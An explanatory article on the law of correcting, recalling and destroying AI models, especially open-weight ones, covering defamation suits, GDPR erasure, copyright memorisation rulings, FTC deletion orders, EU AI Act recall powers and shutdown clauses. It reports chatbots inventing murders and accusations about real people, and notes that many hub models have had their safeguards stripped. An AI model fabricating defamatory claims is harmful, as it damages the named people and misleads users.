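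The ruling leaves most of the difficult questions open. Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory only for the purposes of its motion. Adams did not decide whether warnings about accuracy protect Google, or who at the company was responsible for the statements. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because users had seen such warnings, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules at this early stage as unusually permissive, so Starbuck's success so far is weak evidence of how he would do at trial.

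Adams also did not consider what happens when someone runs a downloaded model. She used "Google AI" for all of Google's systems and did not say which of the 22 statements came from Gemma. If a person gets a false statement from Gemma on their own laptop, Google can argue that it supplied only a file and that the statement did not exist until the user asked a question. Starbuck could reply that Google built the model and knew it invented accusations.

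Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring this so early in the case, but the question will matter later if any of the statements came from a downloaded copy. Google could not have corrected that copy, though after Starbuck's warnings it could have stopped offering the file or replaced it.

### Why an invented claim is hard to correct

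If Starbuck wins his injunction, Google will have to work out what to remove. The same problem arises under Article 16 of the GDPR, since a model's false statement may not match any record the developer could correct.

Gemma's answer about Blackburn probably did not come from a document about her, since the model gave much the same answer about other senators. It seems to have produced the kind of story that often follows a question about an accusation against a politician. The model had also learned few facts. Google DeepMind reports that, before its final tuning, it scored 9.5% on Natural Questions, a test made from questions people had typed into Google, while the largest Gemma 3 scored 36.1%. Deleting every page about Blackburn from the training data might lead the model to produce more false claims, because it would have less information about her.

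A developer can search its training data for an address that someone wants erased, but a search for a claim the model invented may find nothing. Even true information about a person can be hard to find. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that OpenAI told a Dutch complainant it could search its training data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had no index by person and could not find every passage about someone.

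Blackburn wanted the model to reflect that nobody had made such an accusation, but this may also be hard to teach, because people seldom write about things that did not happen. A developer could add text stating that nobody had made the accusation to the training data, or edit the weights, though edits often work only for some wordings of a question.

A broader solution would be to train the model not to answer questions about crimes by named people unless it is given a reliable source. This would protect people who never complain, and the behaviour would be part of the weights rather than a separate filter. But the model would also refuse to describe real convictions without a source, and anyone with the weights could undo the change by fine-tuning.

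### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and ChatGPT

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

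*Complaint* (noyb, 2025) relied on the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine but did not ask for compensation.

ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by then, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), because OpenAI had added web search and the chatbot now looked people up. noyb was not satisfied, because the false information might remain in the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block data in answers to certain prompts but could not correct the data.

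Deleting the false story from the weights would be difficult if the model never stored it. The correct details could have come from the training data, but the story of the murders that connected them was invented. Press coverage of Holmen's complaint has since put that story on the web, so another model could learn it there and repeat it without his denial.

Holmen has not yet won an order. The Irish regulator became lead authority in June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. Regulators have achieved little through formal decisions in such cases. Italy's 15 million euro fine over ChatGPT was the only final decision in Europe about the chatbot's launch, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

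The Dutch complainant got a modest result. OpenAI supplied a copy of the personal data it held and promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The complainant was dissatisfied with OpenAI's first reply but did not respond when the regulator later asked if the matter was settled, so the regulator closed the case. A promise like this would not help Holmen much, because a model can still invent a crime about him if his details are left out of training.

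### What a successful claimant could obtain

If Holmen wins, OpenAI will have to change ChatGPT for every user, and the regulator can test the result by asking the chatbot about him. Any fine would go to the state, so he would need a separate claim for compensation.

The same order against an open-weight developer would help less, because copies of the old model that people had kept would still generate the false story. The web search that helped Holmen is also not part of a model's weights. Each holder would have to connect the model to a search engine, and someone running Gemma offline on a phone has no web search.

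Damages don't depend on retrieving copies, so Starbuck could in principle collect the same sum whether a statement came from Gemini or from Gemma. But he has to prove that someone other than himself received the statement. Google may have records of conversations on its own servers, but it gets none from a copy of the model running on a stranger's laptop. The injunction he wants could cover Google's services and download pages, but it would not bind people who already had the weights. A ban on repeating the 22 statements would also not stop the model from generating new false ones.

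People who are not public figures face an easier legal test in the United States. In Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, they can win by showing that the publisher was negligent about the truth. They are more likely to have trouble finding out that a model has said something false about them. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a downloaded copy of Gemma to summarise job applications, and the model adds a conviction that an applicant doesn't have. The applicant may be rejected without learning why.

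If she does find out, she should complain first to the agency, which can correct her file and stop using the model for that purpose. In the EU she can demand that correction under Article 16, whether or not the weights contain personal data, because the summary itself is about her. She should also write to the developer and keep a dated copy of the letter, since Starbuck's case for malice relies heavily on the warnings he sent.

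Open weights would make it easier for the applicant to prove what the model does. Google objected that Starbuck had not given the exact prompts behind the statements, and a hosted model may change before a trial. Her expert could download the same version of Gemma and give it her application again, even years later.

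## Can a court or regulator order a model destroyed once it has been copied?

Unlike Robby Starbuck, who objects to particular statements, some claimants object to how a developer trained its model and want the whole model destroyed. Copyright courts, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and European data protection authorities can all order a company to delete unlawful material, and the FTC has made several companies destroy algorithms. None of them appears to have ordered a developer to delete weights it had already published. Such an order would bind the developer but not the other people who have copies.

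### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost word for word when asked simple questions. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports. The lyrics' tokens had very high probabilities, often close to 100%, which was one sign of memorisation, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

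EU law has a copyright exception that allows people to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to making a training dataset but not to training that leaves the works in the model.

The same court gave fuller reasons on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a second case, against Suno, an American company whose hosted service generates songs. Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that two Suno models contained six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". German law defines a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the senses, even if only through a machine. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs. When GEMA's staff entered only a song's lyrics, title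 and genre, the service produced recognisable versions of the original music. A composer could set the same lyrics in the same genre to almost any melody, so the court ruled out coincidence and concluded that the models' parameters contained the songs.

Suno replied that its models held only statistical patterns. The court compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file, both of which are copies. The court also held that a model can be a copy even if getting the work out takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access, unlike Suno's customers. On this reasoning, weights that are a copy would still be one if the developer supplied an output filter with them.

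The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* (2026), agrees that a model infringes copyright if it can substantially reproduce a work, but thinks courts should be suspicious of prompts designed to make it do so. Few people would use Suno to listen to "Rasputin". GEMA entered one prompt 176 times, but the court said that repetition did not steer the output, because each run started from the same model and the same input. The court's reasoning is convincing on whether the song is in the model, but it shows little about how often ordinary users would hear it, which matters more for damages.

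Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the first case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, and Suno can appeal too. Förster (2026) reports that some German legal scholars agree with the court that memorisation is copying. The EU's Court of Justice may settle that question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, which is expected to deal with memorisation, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports.

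GEMA did not ask the court to have Suno's models destroyed. Suno must stop storing the six works in its models in Germany and stop offering those models there, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It could comply by retraining, buying a licence or withdrawing from Germany. Suno told the court that it no longer kept any weights on German servers, but too late for the judges to consider this.

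### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of a connection with the UK, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing, possessing or distributing an "infringing copy" that someone else made.

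On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith held, in Getty's favour, that something intangible can be an infringing copy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, she also found that Stability had imported the model by offering the weights for people in the UK to download, and that it would have had reason to know if the model was an infringing copy. Getty still lost because she found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

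Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It had not argued that the weights contained copies of its photographs. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained any such copies.

The rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that particular songs came out of particular models, while Getty did not try to show that its photographs were in the weights. An English judge who saw evidence like GEMA's might find that a model contains copies. Getty's theory would also have wider effects than GEMA's, because it could make a model unlawful because of any photograph used in training, whereas the Munich court's reasoning applies only to works the model has memorised.

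The High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and important and saying the appeal had a real prospect of success. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

If Getty wins, Stability may be liable for the downloadable version but not for the hosted one. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the hosted version's weights stay on servers outside the UK, so nobody imports them. Stability could then keep selling access to British customers as long as it stopped publishing the weights in the UK.

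### How much of a book is in the weights

Under the Munich approach, a model's legal status depends on which works it has memorised. The court cited *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), which measured memorisation of 50 books in 17 open-weight models.

They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so to reach 50% the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). A model that had learned only an author's style would score far lower.

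By this test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a Llama model of similar size from the previous year. The researchers could also make the newer model write out nearly the whole book from the opening words of the first chapter. But most of the models had not memorised most of the books, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

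Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in the United States for training Llama on their books. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on that claim, finding that the training was fair use on the evidence before the court. The authors' own expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. J. K. Rowling would have much stronger evidence that Llama can reproduce passages from hers.

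Published weights help with proof here too, because researchers can read the exact probability of every token.

### What a copyright ruling would mean for people who have copies

If the Munich court is right, someone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B in Germany makes a new copy of much of a Harry Potter book on a disk there, so the uploader's location makes no difference. Every compressed or fine-tuned version that still contains the text would also be a copy.

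A judgment against Meta would not bind these holders. The copyright owner would have to sue each one, and could start with the companies that are easiest to find. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that companies using AI can also face injunctions and claims for damages. Under German law, an owner can get an injunction against someone who did not know about the infringement, but damages only if that person acted intentionally or negligently. The travel company that fine-tuned a published model could therefore have to stop using it without owing damages for past use.

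Jonas, who runs a model on his laptop, is better protected. German law allows individuals to make single copies for private use unless the source is obviously unlawful. As long as courts disagree about whether weights are copies of the works they were trained on, a file on a well-known hub is hardly an obviously unlawful source.

German copyright law also allows a copyright owner to demand that an infringer destroy any unlawful copies it owns or possesses and recall unlawful copies from distributors, unless this would be disproportionate. A developer could only delete its own files and ask hubs and business customers to delete theirs. A court might also find it disproportionate to destroy a model for memorising six songs out of millions, especially if the developer could pay for a licence.

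A licence could also solve the problem of copies that the developer can't reach. If GEMA or a publisher sold a developer a licence that covered everyone who had the weights, existing copies would become lawful without anyone having to update a file. But payment usually wouldn't satisfy people who want their personal data erased. Paying Mia Müller, for example, would not take her address out of circulation.

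Under the current ruling in England, holders of Stable Diffusion do not have to destroy their copies, although an image they generate could still infringe someone's copyright. If Getty wins its appeal, a business that has the model could be liable once it has reason to believe that the model is an infringing copy, and widespread reporting of the judgment might give it that reason. The court could then order the business to hand over its copy for destruction. People who import a copy for private and domestic use would not be liable for importing it.

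### The FTC's orders to delete algorithms

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, along with specific laws such as the one protecting children's data online. Since 2019 it has often required companies that obtained data improperly to delete both the data and what they built from it. A company that kept the algorithm would keep most of the benefit of breaking the law.

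The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it used millions of their facial images to develop the technology. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 order gave it 90 days to delete all models and algorithms developed even partly from users' biometric data, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model had used none of that data, so it already had a replacement.

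WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said the companies had collected children's data without parental permission. In 2022 they agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data and to pay $1.5 million.

The orders against Everalbum and WW covered what the companies themselves held. The FTC went further in December 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system often mistook innocent customers for suspected shoplifters, some of whom staff then followed or searched. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them. It also had to identify the third parties, other than government bodies, that had received the images or algorithms, tell them to delete what they had received, and demand written confirmation.

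The FTC's order against Rite Aid is the closest the agency has come to requiring the recall of a model, but only Rite Aid had to obey it. A supplier that ignored Rite Aid's letter requesting deletion would not have broken the order, although the FTC could investigate the supplier's own conduct. An open-weight developer under a similar order could write only to the few recipients it knows.

All three companies settled, so no court has had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a model. None of them had published its weights. If a developer had, an order to delete the model would remove only the developer's own copy, and everyone who had downloaded it, including competitors, would keep theirs. This would punish the developer but do little for the people whose data it had used.

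### Erasure orders by European data protection authorities

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban processing and order a controller to erase personal data and notify recipients of the data. The Court of Justice held in March 2024, in a case about a Hungarian local council, that an authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the people concerned have not asked for it. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 confirms that an authority can order the erasure of a whole model if no milder measure is possible and erasure is proportionate.

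An order to destroy a model binds the controller that receives it. The authority could make separate orders against companies that hold copies, if the weights contain personal data and the company's own use of them is unlawful. It could order the travel company to delete its fine-tuned model, but it could not order Jonas to delete his copy while he keeps it for household use.

No European authority appears to have ordered a developer to erase published weights. Italy's data protection authority came closest in January 2025, when it told the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Apple and Google removed DeepSeek's app from their Italian stores. But the order concerned the chatbot, and people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models or use them through other companies.

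In 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, but the agreement did not cover any model already trained on them. In August 2025 xAI, which develops Grok, published the weights of Grok 2, a model it had first released a year earlier. It is unclear whether the posts were used to train it. If they were, a regulator that wanted the model erased would have needed to act before the weights were published.

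In January 2025 a South Korean regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built from Kakao Pay users' data without their consent. Alipay used the model itself and had not published it, so the regulator knew which company had to delete it.

Even when a company has the only copy, a foreign regulator may struggle to enforce an order against it. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database from photos it found online. Authorities in France, Greece and Italy ordered it in 2022 to delete the data of people in their countries. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, noting that earlier fines had not changed its behaviour, and began looking into whether its directors could be personally liable.

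## Can a regulator recall an open-weight model?

Orders to destroy a model usually respond to how a company obtained its training data. A regulator may also want people to stop using a model because it is dangerous, as a product safety agency does with a heater that catches fire. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such requests. This power lets it stop a developer from supplying the weights, but it has no practical way to disable copies people already have.

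### What recall and withdrawal mean for a file

Under Article 3 of the Act, recall means any measure that aims to return an AI system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

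Returning or remotely disabling a weights file is not realistic, because holders can keep a copy and run it offline. A company can take a model out of service by stopping the program that runs it, but the developer can't do this for the company. A developer could publish its model with software that requires permission before each use, but holders could load the weights into a different program.

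A developer can withdraw a model more easily, by taking down its own page, asking hubs to remove other copies and telling companies to stop selling access.

Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a developer that asks every holder it knows to delete the weights has arguably carried out a recall even if they all ignore the request. An open-weight developer can therefore comply, though the public may gain little. Private users fall outside the definition of recall because they are not deployers, so Jonas, the amateur with a compressed model on his laptop, could go on using it.

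The definitions cover AI systems, meaning working products such as chatbots. The Act also applies the word "recall" to models without defining it, and the Commission would probably interpret it the same way.

### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for the most extreme cases.

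Although the Commission "requests" the measure, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry it out. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than 9 billion euros. A developer could argue that failing to retrieve copies it can't locate is neither intentional nor negligent. The Commission might reply that publishing a dangerous model without any way to contact its users was itself negligent.

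The European Commission started enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Amendments to the Act that came into force six days earlier did not change that date. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission regards technical discussions with developers as its first tool, and it does not appear to have requested a recall in its first four months of enforcement. Before requesting one, it may hold a formal dialogue with the developer, and the developer can offer binding commitments to reduce a serious risk. Christoph also warns that the responsible unit is small, and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. Tracking down copies across hubs would take up much of the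 staff's time.

Inspecting an open-weight model is much easier than recalling one. Draft rules would let the Commission examine a developer's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission can already download published weights and test them without asking anyone.

A request under Article 93 would also apply only to the EU market. A developer could stop offering its model there and keep supplying it everywhere else, and someone in Paris could then download it from a mirror in another country.

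### Recalling a product built on the model

Companies that build products on an open-weight model may be easier to reach than the people who hold the weights. Suppose a software company uses Gemma to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to recruitment agencies. The Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk. If the company has reason to think that its tool breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

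The company knows its customers because they pay it. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the company can switch it off for all of them. If agencies have installed the tool on their own computers, the company can send an update or write to them. National authorities can also order an agency to stop using a dangerous tool, because their powers extend to deployers. But Gemma would remain available, and another company could build a tool with the same fault.

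These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### California's shutdown clause

For much of 2024, California's legislature considered whose copies of a model a developer should have to be able to shut down. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered very large models, including any trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times as many as had been used for any existing model. Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, unless it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. Legislators changed the definition of a full shutdown several times.

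| Version of the bill | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June 2024 | Copies and derivatives held by the developer or a computing cluster's operator, except those supplied under a standard public licence |
| 18 June 2024, committee's proposal | The model, and derivatives that the developer controls |
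| 29 August 2024, as passed | The model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them |

The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not make clear who counted as "a person". If the phrase meant anyone, a developer would have needed a way to switch off strangers' copies before it could start training a model it planned to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, says in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill was never intended to make developers responsible for copies of open-weight models in other people's hands.

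The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the June wording would still require developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might make them liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing. It also found the exception for public licences hard to interpret.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed limiting the shutdown requirement to derivative models under the developer's control. Developers could then put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware running the model instead of in the model itself. The committee assured people who download models that the models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

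The committee also closed a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the rules no longer applied.

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* instead addressed the danger before release, barring developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a catastrophe, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. This was a sensible division, but it made the developer's tests before release far more important, because no shutdown could correct a mistake afterwards.

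Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models and ignored how and where people used them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). These reasons had little to do with shutdown. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a draft of the bill's successor, SB 53, called only for developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Newsom signed a later version in September 2025.

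### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Developers have voluntarily withdrawn open-weight models, and other people have kept supplying them. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published two versions of WizardLM-2, a language model, and took them down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or harmful output. Other people had copies by then and uploaded them to Hugging Face again, and commercial services sold access to the larger version.

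Microsoft had published both versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so it couldn't use copyright to make people take their copies down. A developer that received a recall request from the Commission would have the same problem if it had used this licence. The team had also announced a third version, but its weights never became public because the team had not released them before the withdrawal.

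In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion 1.5's training images. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

Runway, the New York company that had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face about eight months later. It described the removal as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention the Stanford findings. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed it to another copy. Volunteers soon put up a mirror on Hugging Face, and in some months the mirror has had more than a million downloads.

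Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the right to restrict use of the model remotely if someone breaks its terms, but the weights contain nothing that would let a developer do this. The licence also lets people redistribute the model, so a mirror does not need Runway's permission.

A regulator can get a faster result from a hosted image generator. X, for example, can change Grok for every user at once. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Act has also, since 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.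 The ban gives companies a strong reason not to run an old version without safeguards. The Act does not bind private users, though criminal law still applies to the images they make.

### The measures against DeepSeek

Regulators who acted against DeepSeek in 2025 left its open-weight models in circulation, but this was not necessarily a failure, because their main concern was that DeepSeek's chatbot sent users' personal data to China. Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February, and the app returned to stores in April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's products from government devices.

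None of this stopped people from running DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had published in January under the permissive MIT licence. Within a week Hugging Face's chief executive counted more than 500 derivatives with 2.5 million downloads. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their own cloud services by the end of the month. In February the American company Perplexity published a version that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship.

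Open weights let people keep using R1 without sending anything to DeepSeek, because they could run it on a laptop or an American cloud service. This would not help if the danger were in the weights themselves, for instance if R1 gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

South Korea's suspension also had a limit that would apply to any app. The regulator withdrew the app but did not recall it, so people who had already installed it could keep using it. The regulator could only advise them not to enter personal information.

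### How often other recalls succeed

Recalls of physical products are seldom complete. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has estimated that about a quarter of recalled cars go unrepaired, even though repairs are usually free. For cheaper products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled items overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. Most of the corrected items were still in warehouses and shops, where companies could find them. A copy of a model's weights on a well-known hub is similarly easy to find, but a copy on someone's laptop is not.

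Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because its battery could catch fire. Samsung and the phone networks could contact many buyers and offer refunds or replacements, and an update stopped the remaining American phones from charging. Verizon at first refused to send the update because some customers might have no other phone in an emergency. By January 2017 Samsung had recovered about 96% of the phones. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who have copies and no way to update those copies.

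A seller that keeps control of a digital copy can recall it almost completely. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the publisher that supplied them lacked the rights. Amazon refunded the buyers, but the deletion caused such anger that its chief executive apologised. The same kind of control over an AI model would reassure a regulator, but it would worry anyone who depends on the model.

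Log4j, a free software component that records what a program does, is a closer comparison. Programmers had built it into many products by December 2021, when security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it. Its maintainers had no list of users and published a corrected version for others to install. Two years later, the security company Veracode found versions with the original flaw in only 2.8% of the applications it examined, but about a third used a much older version that had received no security fixes since 2015.

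Users can replace even widely copied software when they have a strong reason to. Log4j users had one because its flaw let attackers take over their computers, whereas a model that reveals Mia Müller's address does not threaten the company running it. Installing a corrected Log4j was also simpler than repeating months of fine-tuning on a new model. A correction to a model's weights would probably spread more slowly than the Log4j fix, unless the fault harmed the people holding copies.

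Even a hosted model may not stay switched off. A US government restriction led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but the government lifted it after nearly three weeks, once the company had agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A regulator that withdraws an open-weight model may have the same problem with competing models, in addition to the copies already in circulation.

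### Hubs, cloud services and app stores

Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and the same is probably true of withdrawals. Most people download a model from a hub, use it through a cloud service or install an app, and a regulator can identify the companies that run these.

Hubs can remove exact copies easily. Hugging Face keeps a hash of each large file, so it could find copies of withdrawn weights even if someone uploaded them under a new name. Matching hashes would miss fine-tuned and compressed versions, whose hashes differ. A hub could find some of those by checking which parent models their makers name, as the CNIL's Genmod tool does.

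Hubs do not always remove the models they could remove. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The tags make these models easy to find, but it is hard to decide which ones to remove, because security researchers and novelists have legitimate reasons to use a model that does not refuse their requests. If Hugging Face removed every model with such a tag, uploaders could stop using the tags.

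Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to send its request to a hub that only stores other people's models. The Commission or a national authority would have to rely on another law, such as the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to act on reports of illegal content. Berlin's commissioner used that act against DeepSeek's app. In the United States, an order to remove weights might conflict with constitutional free speech protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

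Removing a model from one hub can also leave copies on others. Alibaba's ModelScope is in China, where an EU regulator has little influence. Microsoft's team made the larger WizardLM-2 model from Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral first published as a torrent in April 2024. People who download a torrent get the file from each other's computers, so there is no hub that a regulator could order to remove it.

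Cloud services may be the most effective place to enforce a withdrawal of the largest models. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the whole file in memory therefore takes at least twelve H200s, which few private users can afford. Most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it, and that company can stop offering it to all its customers at once. A user could still rent the chips and load the weights without telling the cloud company which model they were running. Smaller models don't need a cloud service, and compression keeps increasing the number that run on a laptop.

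App stores can sometimes delete apps that people have already installed. In March 2011 Google remotely deleted malicious apps from Android phones after removing them from its store. An order to Google could similarly remove an app with a dangerous model built in from users' phones. However, many people run models through general-purpose programs such as LM Studio, which load whatever weights the user has saved. Deleting such a program would disable all the user's models, including harmless ones, until the user installed another program to open the files.

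## Who is responsible for a fine-tuned version?

Much of what hubs, cloud services and app stores supply consists of versions that other people have made from the developer's original model. When such a version does harm, the original developer, the person who fine-tuned it or the company that uses it may be responsible. Data protection law, the AI Act and product liability law assign responsibility differently.

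Suppose a developer trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes it. A small software firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of conversations between pharmacists and customers. An online pharmacy buys the result and puts it in an app that answers questions about medicines. The original model has memorised Mia Müller's address and confuses two medicines with similar names.

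### Inherited data under the GDPR

The software firm decided to train on the pharmacists' conversations, so it is normally the controller for them. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, an EU training module, explains that a company needs its own legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data, even if the data were collected for another purpose. Customers described their symptoms to get advice, not to train a model. Those symptoms are health data, so the GDPR's stricter rules also apply. If the pharmacy supplied the conversations and the firm used them only on the pharmacy's instructions, the pharmacy is the controller and the firm is a "processor", with fewer duties. But the firm becomes a controller if it then uses the same conversations to build a product for other clients.

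The firm never chose to have Mia's address, which came with the download. If the weights contain personal data, the firm still becomes a controller for the address as soon as it stores the weights for its own purposes. If they don't, as Hamburg's regulator argues, the firm's duties to Mia begin only when its model outputs her address.

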